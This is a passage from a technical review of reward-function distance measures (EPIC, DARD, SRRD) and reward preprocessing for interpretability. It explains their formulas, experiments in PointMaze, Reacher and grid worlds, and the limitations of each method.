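| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 h 52 min | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 min | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 h 16 min | 0.316 |
| Training policies on the rewards (estimate) | 4 h 6 min | – |

The paper's text gives 31 hours for NPEC instead of 8, but even 8 hours is twice as long as it took to train the policies. How much faster EPIC is than policy training depends on the precision an auditor needs. At full precision, EPIC took nearly half as long as training. The quick version was more than 800 times faster than training and still had a narrower interval than NPEC.

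ERC captures one similarity between rewards that EPIC misses. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC puts every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they had nothing in common. ERC puts a running reward closer to a backflip reward if both favour the same direction. Gleave and colleagues think ERC may be attractive in some circumstances because it is easy to implement, but they advise against relying on it alone.

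### Tests on learned rewards

The most informative experiment used PointMaze, in which the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards, all from synthetic data generated with the ground-truth reward. They fitted one by regression on the true reward values and another to comparisons of trajectories. They learned the other two with *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which trains a policy, called the generator, to imitate an expert while a reward network learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other depended on the state and the action.

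They then measured each reward's distance from the ground truth under three coverage distributions, which came from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. To check the distances, they trained new policies on every reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze runs straight into the wall. The table gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000 and average returns under the ground-truth reward, where values closer to zero are better. The last row, Mirage, is a reward they wrote by hand to fool the method.

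| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

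Of the four learned rewards, the regression and preference rewards are within 0.1 of the ground truth, and policies trained on them did about as well as policies trained on the ground truth. The two AIRL rewards are at least 0.4 away, and policies trained on them did badly in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues also trained policies on intermediate versions of the rewards, taken during reward training, and found that distance and regret were closely related, with lower regret for versions closer to the ground truth.

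The distances are less useful for choosing between the two good rewards. The preference reward is at least about twice as far from the ground truth as the regression reward, but it gave the better return in the changed maze. Training on it also gave a better return there than training on the ground truth, which can only be due to how policy training went. The sample is also small, with four learned rewards in one simple maze.

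The AIRL rows show a fault that auditors would miss if they used the common check of looking only at the generator policies, which are trained alongside the rewards. In the original maze, the generators for the two rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, as good as policies trained on the ground truth. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generators took, but not on those a new policy takes while learning from scratch.

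### Which transitions to compare on

Across these three coverage distributions, none of the four learned rewards' EPIC distances changed by as much as a factor of two, and the order of the rewards stayed the same. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, were much less stable. Under NPEC with random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the ground truth as the preference reward, but with expert coverage it was only twice as far. Under ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

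Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions. One of them, Jail, confined a randomly acting agent to a tiny square that did not contain the goal. On Jail, the regression reward, which was the best of the four learned rewards, had a distance of 0.71 from the ground truth, about what an unrelated reward would have. The AIRL reward that uses actions had a smaller distance. Another distribution came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal, and there the two AIRL rewards swapped ranks. The paper's text reports only one change in EPIC's ranking across the four distributions, but its table shows these two.

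Mirage shows how a bad reward can get a good score. It is identical to the ground truth except near one state, the mirage, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. The mirage lies far from the start, on the other side of the wall. A policy trained on Mirage learns to go there, and its return is as bad as that of a policy trained on the worst learned reward.

Whether EPIC detects this depends on whether the sample contains the mirage. An agent acting at random rarely reaches it, and the distance is only 17 (all distances here are multiplied by 1,000), which would make Mirage look better than any of the learned rewards. The expert heads for the goal and practically never goes near the mirage, so the distance under expert coverage is 0.05, the same as the estimate for the ground truth compared with itself. The mixture of expert and random actions often gets around the wall and then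 strays from the expert's route, visiting the mirage often enough to raise the distance to 397.

Under random coverage, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.5 to 35, a relative error of 108%, compared with less than 1% for the learned rewards. A few rare transitions determined the result. An interval this wide gives an auditor reason to collect more data. Under expert coverage, the interval ran from about 0.02 to 0.09, which would not have alerted an auditor to a problem.

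Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that is broad over plausible transitions. An expert's rollouts are too narrow, and independently drawn states and next states waste most of the sample on jumps that no agent could make. They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but how tight this limit is depends on how well the distribution covers the transitions that the optimal policies take. They correctly add that every black-box test of a reward has this limitation, including the rollout method, but the two methods test different transitions. Training a policy on Mirage found the mirage because training searches for high reward, which a fixed sample of transitions does not do. The mixture worked in this maze, but six of the seven distributions that Gleave and colleagues tried gave Mirage a distance below 0.05, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault cannot tell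 in advance which kind of sample will contain it.

### Later uses

Most later work uses EPIC to evaluate new ways of learning rewards. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid according to how well an image of it matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". No ground-truth reward exists for kneeling, so they used states labelled by hand as kneeling or not and measured the EPIC distance between their reward and the labels. They report that this distance correlated well with the performance of the trained policies.

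Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, scored reward models on 2,454 trajectories from five text-based environments. A model trained only on household tasks had an average distance of 0.21 in the household environment and between 0.41 and 0.62 in the other four. When rewards depend only on the state, canonicalisation only shifts and rescales the values, so both groups skip it and use the plain Pearson distance.

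Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used the EPIC distance to choose among many skills a robot had already learned. Each skill had its own reward, and they picked the skill whose reward was closest to that of a new task. On reaching and pushing tasks, this worked about as well as trying the skills out in the environment, but it requires a known reward for the new task.

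A low distance does not guarantee that a reward will train a good policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code over several rounds. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, the systems' rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four locomotion and reaching tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45 away, compared with 0.74. But among the systems' rewards, distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy scored (rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08).

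This fits the pattern in PointMaze, where distance separated good rewards from bad ones but did not rank the good ones correctly. The design of the newer study may also have weakened the link. The transitions came from a competent policy, the kind of narrow coverage that failed to expose Mirage. The manipulation score counted successful episodes, which the benchmark's step-by-step reward does not measure. The training budget was deliberately modest, so a reward with shaping that speeds up learning could outperform an equivalent reward without it, and EPIC is designed to ignore that difference.

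## What goes wrong when the distance queries transitions that cannot happen?

EPIC draws the state and the next state independently when it computes a canonical reward, so many of the transitions it evaluates could never occur. This does no harm with a hand-written reward, because the formula gives its intended value for any input. But a reward network learns only from transitions that some agent made. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. This transition is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's score for it is likely to be arbitrary.

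These scores also affect the canonical rewards of ordinary transitions. The canonical reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ includes the average rewards for jumping from $s$ and from $s'$ to a random state. If most of those jumps are impossible, both averages are computed mostly from arbitrary numbers.

EPIC evaluates impossible transitions so that the distance doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A move that is impossible in the simulator may be possible where the system is deployed, and two reward functions that disagree only about that move could then lead to different behaviour. Wulfe and colleagues accept that one could justifiably call such functions different. But if the dynamics will stay roughly the same, a large EPIC distance may reflect only differences in rewards that no policy will ever receive.

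### Drawing next states from a transition model

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which needs a model $T$ of how the environment responds to actions. It replaces EPIC's canonical form with

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the model predicts after a random action in $s$, and $S''$ is a state it predicts after a random action in $s'$. As in EPIC, the final step is to compute the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution.

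Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ adds the following to each term:

| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma R(s',A,S'')$ | $\gamma^2\Phi(S'')-\gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-R(s,A,S')$ | $-\gamma\Phi(S')+\Phi(s)$ |
| $-\gamma R(S',A,S'')$ | $-\gamma^2\Phi(S'')+\gamma\Phi(S')$ |

After averaging, the right-hand column sums to zero, so shaping has no effect on the transformed reward. This is true for any transition model, even a wrong one.

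The first three terms evaluate only transitions that are possible under the model. The last term can still include impossible ones, because $S''$ follows from $s'$ and not from $S'$. Suppose a robot in a doorway steps right to $s'$. $S'$ might be one step left of the doorway and $S''$ two steps right of it, so the last term would evaluate a jump of three steps. The term is needed to cancel the potentials of $S'$ and $S''$ that remain from the two terms before it. However, a three-step jump is much closer to the training data than a jump across the room.

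In the two-state example, every move is possible and a random action is equally likely to lead to either state, so DARD and EPIC give the same canonical rewards.

### Two tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without hitting balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. They fitted one reward by regression and another to synthetic preferences, then trained policies on both.

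They also included two rewards to help diagnose EPIC's errors. One is a hand-written reward that equals the shaped ground truth on every possible transition and gives random noise on impossible ones. The other is a regression reward whose training data paired each state with randomly chosen next states, like the pairs that EPIC evaluates. The table gives distances from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000, using transitions from a policy that acted at random. Returns are calculated with the ground-truth reward.

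| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped ground truth | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, noise if impossible | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, random pairs | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
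| Preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward trains policies as good as those trained on the shaped ground truth, but its EPIC distance of 690 is close to the 707 of an unrelated reward. Canonicalisation increased the distance, since the plain Pearson distance without it was 642. The error comes from evaluating the network on kinds of transition that were missing from its training data. When the network is trained on random pairs, which include those transitions, the EPIC distance falls from 690 to 14.4.

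The size of this effect is partly due to the test's design. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls network features that are susceptible to the problem. One is the squared change in the other balls' positions, which becomes huge when the balls teleport. Reacher is the fairer test because its network receives the plain state, action and next state.

There, EPIC puts the preference reward nearer to the ground truth than the regression reward, although the policy trained on the preference reward has a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the other. This ordering is uncertain, because the distances of 165 and 182 have standard errors of 3.9 and 10.8, and with transitions from an expert policy they are 170 and 175. But EPIC clearly fails to separate a reward that works from one that doesn't. DARD correctly puts the regression reward nearer, at 49.7 against 63.5 with transitions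 from random actions and 184 against 251 with expert transitions. Even so, an auditor could hardly tell from distances of 49.7 and 63.5 alone that one policy earns less than half as much as the other.

Each environment has only two rewards of the kind people learn in practice. For a broader test, Wulfe and colleagues wrote 128 more rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting its three components (distance to the target, action size and a bonus for reaching the target). Rewards with smaller DARD distances generally trained better policies. The exceptions included some rewards that were close to the ground truth but gave little guidance on the way to the target, so policies needed more training than they got.

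### When the transition model is wrong

An auditor rarely has a perfect model of the environment, so Wulfe and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks trained to predict the next state. For random actions, the results hardly changed. The regression and preference rewards scored 29.0 and 108 in Bouncing Balls, and 46.6 and 63.4 in Reacher. DARD predicts only one step at a time, so errors don't build up as they would over a simulated trajectory.

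The learned model did less well on the expert's transitions in Reacher, where it lowered the regression reward's distance from 184 to 143 and the preference reward's from 251 to 210. The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, where a tiny movement can determine whether it earns the bonus. The learned model exaggerated these movements and often predicted a position clearly outside the bonus zone. Such positions are easier for the reward networks to score, so the networks looked more accurate than they were.

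The same kind of error could hide a serious fault. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving transition model that never predicts a collision, because collisions are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a DARD distance of zero. The distance would still reveal the difference if the coverage distribution contained collisions, because the first term of the formula evaluates the observed transition directly. An auditor who cares about rare accidents therefore has to include some in the comparison data.

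### When neighbouring transitions have similar rewards

DARD scores a transition relative to others that were possible at about the same point. If these transitions all have nearly the same reward, subtracting one reward from another removes most of the signal and leaves the network's noise.

This happened in PointMaze, the environment that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC. The agent moves only a tiny distance per step, so neighbouring transitions have almost identical rewards. For a regression reward, DARD gave distances of 195 with random actions and 480 with an expert, while EPIC gave 14.8 and 34.2. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 16.3 and 47.5. The Reacher results also come from an environment adapted to suit DARD, because Wulfe and colleagues had lengthened its time steps and added the bonus for reaching the target so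 that neighbouring transitions would have different rewards.

PointMaze was also a favorable test for EPIC because its ground-truth reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state, and networks fitted to that reward tend not to depend on the next state either. Impossible transitions, such as the agent teleporting, therefore have little effect on the EPIC distance, so EPIC's good results on learned rewards in PointMaze are weak evidence that it works well on rewards that do depend on the next state.

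Similar neighbours can also make two very different rewards look identical. Suppose a driver can wait in a car park or take a slip road that leads only to the airport, where the car then stays. The first reward gives 0.2 for each step that ends in the car park, 0 for entering the slip road and 1 for each step that ends at the airport. The second differs only in giving −1 for each step that ends at the airport. With $\gamma=0.9$, waiting forever has a return of 2 under both. Driving to the airport has a return of 9 under the first reward and −9 under the second, so the best policy is to drive under the first and wait under the second.

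On the slip road and at the airport, every action has the same result, so DARD subtracts the airport's reward from itself, leaving 0 whether the original was 1 or −1. In the car park, both reward functions become 0.1 for waiting and −0.1 for leaving after the transformation. The DARD distance is therefore 0, while the EPIC distance is 0.99 if the four possible transitions are equally likely.

### Theoretical objections to DARD

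Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no regret bound, which is a guarantee that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other. The car park example shows that no such guarantee can hold in general if the comparison uses only possible transitions. The distance there is 0, yet a driver who follows the second reward loses 7 under the first.

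This can happen because DARD's transform is not potential shaping. EPIC adds potential shaping and a constant to the reward, so its canonical reward ranks policies as the original did. In DARD, the last term varies from one transition to another, and subtracting it can change which policy is best. Under the first reward, the driver should go to the airport, but under its transformed version, the driver should wait in the car park.

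DARD also ignores only some of the differences that are harmless in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that it standardises potential shaping but not S'-redistribution. Like EPIC, it therefore counts the two rewards for the left turn as different, even though DARD assumes the traffic will stay the same.

Finally, impossible transitions can still change the DARD distance. Suppose three states form a ring, and the agent can either stay or move one place clockwise. When DARD transforms the reward of any possible transition, one of the four jumps in its last term goes anticlockwise, which the agent can never do. Suppose one reward gives 1 for arriving in state 0 and 0 otherwise, and another is the same on all six possible transitions but gives 9 instead of 1 for the anticlockwise jump from state 1 to state 0. The two rewards give every policy the same return. But with $\gamma=0.5$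 and equal weight on the six transitions, their DARD distance is 0.53, and their EPIC distance is 0.48. Using the dynamics does not help here. It helped in the two experiments because the impossible jumps were short and the networks' scores for them were mostly reasonable.

### Samples that cover few transitions

Sometimes an auditor has only a record of the rewards on some observed transitions, and no reward function to query. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies this case. In a ten-by-ten grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, so the record has no rewards for the rest.

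Missing rewards prevent EPIC from removing shaping completely. If only a third of the transitions from $s$ are recorded, and the estimate still divides the sum of their rewards by the full number of transitions, it cancels only about a third of the potential of $s$. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states and a constant reward of 1, which they shaped with random potentials of up to 20. The canonical reward of one transition should have been the same in all 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 with the complete set of transitions, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

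Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). If $\bar R(X,Y)$ stands for the average reward of going from $X$ to $Y$ by a random action, its canonical form is

$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')&+\gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1)+\gamma\bar R(S_1,S_5)-\gamma\bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]\\&-\big[\bar R(s,S_2)+\gamma\bar R(S_2,S_6)-\gamma\bar R(S_3,S_6)\big]\\&-\gamma\bar R(S_3,S_4)\end{aligned}$$

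The state sets come from the record:

- $S_1$ contains the states that follow $s'$, and $S_5$ those that follow $S_1$.
- $S_2$ contains the states that follow $s$, apart from any that end the task, and $S_6$ those that follow $S_2$.
- $S_3$ contains every state in which a recorded transition starts, and $S_4$ the states that follow $S_3$.

SRRD combines the two older distances. It uses the states that actually follow $s$ and $s'$, as DARD does, and also the whole record, through $S_3$ and $S_4$, as EPIC does. Using the whole record makes the result depend less on the immediate surroundings of one transition. This combination alone would not remove all the shaping, so the four terms that contain $S_5$ or $S_6$ remove the rest.

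Two terms still use transitions that may be missing from the data, from $S_4$ to $S_5$ and from $S_3$ to $S_6$. But $S_4$ includes $S_1$, and $S_3$ includes $S_2$, so both terms also cover some ordinary transitions that are likely to be in the data.

The first bracket depends only on $s'$, the second only on $s$, and the last term is constant. If $S_3$ and $S_4$ have the same distribution, the whole addition is potential shaping plus a constant, which is not true of DARD's addition. Nyanhongo and colleagues assume that the two distributions are the same to derive a regret bound. The bound also requires the coverage distribution to include every transition that the optimal policies make. It applies to the exact distance, not to the estimate from a sparse record, which is the case SRRD is for.

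### How strong is the case for SRRD?

Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove a theorem about the three distances, but it supports SRRD less than it seems to. They consider two equivalent rewards recorded on the same transitions and assume that hardly any ordinary steps are missing. Under these assumptions, the shaping left over, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ is the largest unshaped reward.

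In the worst case, however, the proof allows the same amount of leftover shaping, $2M$, for all three. The bounds differ only because the proof divides $2M$ by $Z$ times the number of terms that remain in each formula, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC. A formula with more terms therefore gets a better bound even if it removes no more shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that the order of the bounds may not hold in practice.

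The experiments are better evidence. They used 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, and compared a record drawn from a reward with one drawn from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. They varied coverage by running a random policy between 1 and 2,000 times. SRRD approached 0 at the lowest coverage, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC did little better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

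This test shows only that SRRD recognises equivalent rewards, and a measure that always returned 0 would also have passed. Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore ran another experiment to test whether the distances could also tell rewards apart. They collected behaviour from several agents and obtained many rewards for each. A program then used the nearest known rewards to identify which agent a new reward came from. They made 28 comparisons, using four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records.

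SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of them. Its average lead over both EPIC and DARD was just under 4 percentage points. The lead was larger, on average, for hand-written rewards. In the grid world, Nyanhongo and colleagues had added random shaping, which SRRD is built to remove, to these rewards. SRRD identified 75.8% of them correctly, against 70.0% for DARD and 69.3% for EPIC. On rewards that inverse reinforcement learning had inferred from behaviour, the lead was often smaller, and EPIC or DARD was sometimes more accurate. Neither experiment trained policies on the rewards, so the results don't show whether a small SRRD distance predicts good behaviour.

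A simpler way to partly fix the problem of missing rewards is to divide by the number of transitions in the data instead of the number the formula assumes. Nyanhongo and colleagues found that this generally made the distances more accurate at low coverage. SRRD still did best, but some of the error in the main experiment came from the averaging method rather than the canonical forms.

SRRD also requires a lot of computation. With $N_V$ transitions to compare and $N_M$ state-action pairs for the averages, the computation grows with $N_VN_M^2$, as DARD's does in the same implementation. At the batch sizes that Gleave and colleagues used, that could mean up to 35 trillion evaluations, compared with about a billion for EPIC.

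SRRD's advantage can also disappear when rewards differ by more than shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise to the shaped copies in the grid world. SRRD kept its lead when the noise was no larger than the largest reward. When the noise was up to five times the largest reward, all three distances did about as badly as the plain Pearson distance.

Unlike such a record, a reward network returns a score for every input. An auditor who distrusts its scores for unobserved transitions could discard them and compare the rest with SRRD. This would keep the teleporting robot out of the comparison without requiring a transition model, but the result would depend entirely on which transitions the record contains.

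## How can a shaped reward be rewritten so that a person can read it?

Distances such as EPIC compare rewards with one another, but an auditor who wants to know what a single learned reward encourages has to look at its values. Potential shaping can make those values hard to read by adding large numbers to a simple reward without changing how it ranks policies. EPIC's canonical form removes the shaping, but Gleave and colleagues designed it for measuring distances between rewards. That only requires equivalent rewards to have the same canonical form, whether or not a person can understand it.

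The canonical form is hard to read because the rewards from each state average zero. If one transition has a positive reward, others from the same state must have negative rewards, even if the designer had no view on them. In the two-state example, every transition has a nonzero canonical reward, although $R$ is zero on half of them.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose *reward preprocessing*, a method that searches the rewards equivalent to a learned one for the version that is easiest to read. The auditor then plots that version.

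### Searching for a readable equivalent

The auditor first decides which rewards count as equivalent (written $\sim$) and picks a cost $J$ that is low for readable rewards. The preprocessed reward is the cheapest equivalent one:

$$r'=\underset{\hat r\,\sim\, r}{\arg\min}\;J(\hat r)$$

Jenner and Gleave count two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. They don't count rescaled rewards as equivalent, because a plot can show rewards at any scale. If they did, their search could also lower every cost function they use just by shrinking the reward towards zero.

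The search is then over potentials. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ supplies the potential of each state, and gradient descent solves

$$\min_\theta J(r+F_\theta),\qquad F_\theta(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi_\theta(s')-\Phi_\theta(s)$$

At each step, the program evaluates the learned reward $r$ on a batch of transitions, adds the shaping term $F_\theta$, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the cost. Because $r$ stays fixed, the program never has to differentiate it or inspect its internals, so $r$ could be any kind of network fitted to any kind of human data.

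Jenner and Gleave try two kinds of cost. The first favours *sparse* rewards, which are zero on most transitions, so a reader can concentrate on the few that aren't:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(r(s,a,s'))\big],\qquad f(x)=|x|\ \text{ or }\ \log(1+|x|)$$

The logarithm rises more slowly as rewards grow, so minimizing it can leave a few large rewards while bringing many others close to zero. Counting the non-zero rewards would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient for gradient descent, and a noisy learned reward is hardly ever exactly zero.

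The second cost favours *smooth* rewards, which change little from one step to the next. The reader can then follow the trend and ignore single transitions. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a trajectory, this cost is

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t-r_{t+1})\big]$$

Neither cost function captures everything that makes a reward readable. A reward with one value in one region and another value elsewhere is easy to describe but may not be sparse. Jenner and Gleave therefore suggest running the search with several cost functions and showing the user all the results, sorted from lowest to highest cost if the costs are comparable.

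### The two-state example, rewritten

If $a$ and $b$ are the potentials of states 0 and 1, and $\gamma=0.5$, every shaped version of $R$ has the values

$$0\to0:\ -\tfrac a2\qquad 0\to1:\ 1+\tfrac b2-a\qquad 1\to0:\ \tfrac a2-b\qquad 1\to1:\ 1-\tfrac b2$$

Suppose the cost is the mean absolute reward over the four transitions. The original reward ($a=b=0$) has a cost of 0.5, and the shaped version from the earlier tables ($a=0$, $b=2$) has a cost of 1.

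The cost is made of straight-line pieces, so its minimum lies at a corner, where two of the four rewards are zero. There are six ways to choose the two, and they cost 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 and 1. The cheapest makes both moves free, with $a=4/3$ and $b=2/3$:

| Transition | Original $R$ | Shaped $R$ | EPIC's canonical form | Cheapest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2/3 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
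| 1→0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Mean absolute reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The logarithmic cost gives the same version. The smoothness cost with $f(x)=|x|$ does too if all sequences of three states count equally, except that it leaves the zero point undetermined, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the differences between consecutive rewards.

The lowest-cost version gives a reward of 2/3 for staying in state 1, −2/3 for staying in state 0, and 0 for moving between them. It ranks policies exactly as $R$ does, but a reader could mistake it for what the designer intended. The designer rewarded the move into state 1 and never penalised staying in state 0.

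Rewriting the reward preserves the difference in return between two policies that start in the same state. For example, under every version in the table, staying in state 1 forever has a return 2 higher than leaving it and settling in state 0. Readers can safely use a preprocessed reward to compare policies in this way, but they can't safely infer from a large reward on a particular transition that the designer cared about that transition.

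### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights at the start and the end but not on the route. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turn this comparison into mathematics. They treat states as the nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges, and define the gradient of a potential as the shaping term itself:

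$$(\operatorname{grad}\Phi)(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The return of a trajectory then corresponds to an integral along a path. They call a reward *conservative* if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and they prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

A second quantity, the *curl*, is the difference between the discounted rewards of two two-step routes that share a start and an end. A gradient has zero curl, so shaping can't change the curl of a reward. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 0 can end there by visiting state 1 and returning, or by waiting. Under $R$ the detour earns 1 and waiting earns 0. Under the shaped version the detour earns 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and waiting earns 0, and under the cheapest version the detour earns 0 and waiting earns −1. The detour is better by 1 in all three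 versions. Jenner and colleagues use the curl for proofs, but an auditor could also use it to compare short routes without first choosing a version of the reward.

The *divergence* leads to a standard representative. With equal weights on all states and transitions it is

$$(\operatorname{div}R)(s)=\sum_{\text{out of }s}R-\gamma\sum_{\text{into }s}R$$

Every reward on a finite graph can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a gradient and a divergence-free part. The divergence-free part has the smallest sum of squares of all rewards in the original reward's shaping class. If $\gamma<1$ and every state lies on some loop, linear equations give the potential that turns the original reward into this part.

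Jenner and colleagues made this representative for measuring distances. Its advantages there are that it uses only possible transitions, whereas EPIC and DARD both query impossible ones, and that it always stays in the shaping class, which DARD's transform can leave. It is less suited to reading. In the two-state example, its values are −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, in the order of the table. Squaring penalizes small rewards very little, so the minimum spreads the reward over all four transitions. The absolute value penalizes small rewards at the same rate as large ones, which is why it produces zeros.

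### Recovering simple rewards in grid worlds

Jenner and Gleave first tested preprocessing on rewards they had made more complicated themselves, in a ten-by-ten grid small enough to plot in full. Each square has a circle showing the reward for staying and four triangles showing the rewards for leaving in each direction. The reward and the potential were tables instead of networks, and the cost function weighted every possible transition equally.

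In the Goal environment, the reward is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. This reward was shaped in three ways: with the distance from the goal in horizontal and vertical steps, with the negative of that distance, and with random potentials. All three made the plot much harder to interpret, especially the random potentials. Preprocessing restored each shaped reward to something close to the original and left the unshaped reward largely unchanged.

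The Path environment is a harder test because its reward isn't sparse. The reward favours a diagonal path to the goal, so even the original version has a fairly high cost. The shaped versions have higher costs, and the search recovered a reward similar to the original, with the path visible again.

The choice between $|x|$ and the logarithm made very little difference, though on Path the logarithmic sparsity cost gave a slightly less symmetric result. This may be because the logarithmic problem has local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. With a table of potentials and $f(x)=|x|$, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is global.

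### Learned rewards after preprocessing

A learned reward may not be equivalent to anything simple. Jenner and Gleave used synthetic data to train rewards for both grids, some from preference comparisons and others by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The preference rewards still looked very noisy after preprocessing. The goal tended to stand out a little more, but neither version was easy to understand. The adversarial rewards were further from the ground truth, and no shaping could make them match it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also produced the worst of the learned rewards in PointMaze.

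Their other test was mountain car, a standard control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The task has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time while an expert drove five episodes. They trained one reward on comparisons generated from the ground truth, and another on comparisons generated after shaping the ground truth with the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. The shaping imitates people who already give credit for partial progress.

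Preprocessing simplified both curves and helped most with the reward learned from shaped preferences. Sparsity worked better than smoothness here. Some noise remained in every curve.

### What the leftover noise means

Jenner and Gleave conclude that this noise is probably an accurate reflection of errors in the learned reward. If the learned reward were only a shaped copy of a simple ground truth, that ground truth would be among the rewards the search could reach. So when the result is noisy, either the search has failed or the learned reward isn't equivalent to the ground truth. To test for a failed search, they ran it on mountain car rewards that they had shaped by hand. For two simple shapings, it recovered the ground truth up to a constant.

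In the grid worlds, most of a learned reward's error would survive preprocessing, and a reader would see it, if the errors were independent and of similar size on every transition. The grid has 460 possible transitions, 100 for staying put and 360 for moving to a neighbouring square, but a potential has only 100 values, one for each square. By the decomposition in *Calculus on MDPs*, the best potential would therefore remove on average 100/460, or about 22%, of the errors' squared size.

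The argument is weaker for mountain car. In the hand-shaped test, a third, more complicated shaping came out much simpler but not fully clean, so some of the leftover noise could come from the search. The objective was also computed on the expert transitions used for the plots, and on such transitions a flexible enough potential can remove almost anything.

In the two-state example, an expert who starts in state 0 moves to state 1 and stays, so the sample contains only 0→1 and 1→1. A potential of 2 on both states sets both rewards to zero. The plot is then a flat line, and the only non-zero rewards, −1 each, are on the two transitions that the expert never makes. In any deterministic task with a deterministic expert, using the expert's return from each state as the potential likewise sets the reward to zero on every transition the expert makes. So the noise in the mountain car plots shows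 that training a small network did not produce a potential that removes it, but such a potential could exist. A clean curve would not show that the reward is good either, because a bad reward could be flattened in the same way. Including transitions from less competent policies would make such flattening much harder.

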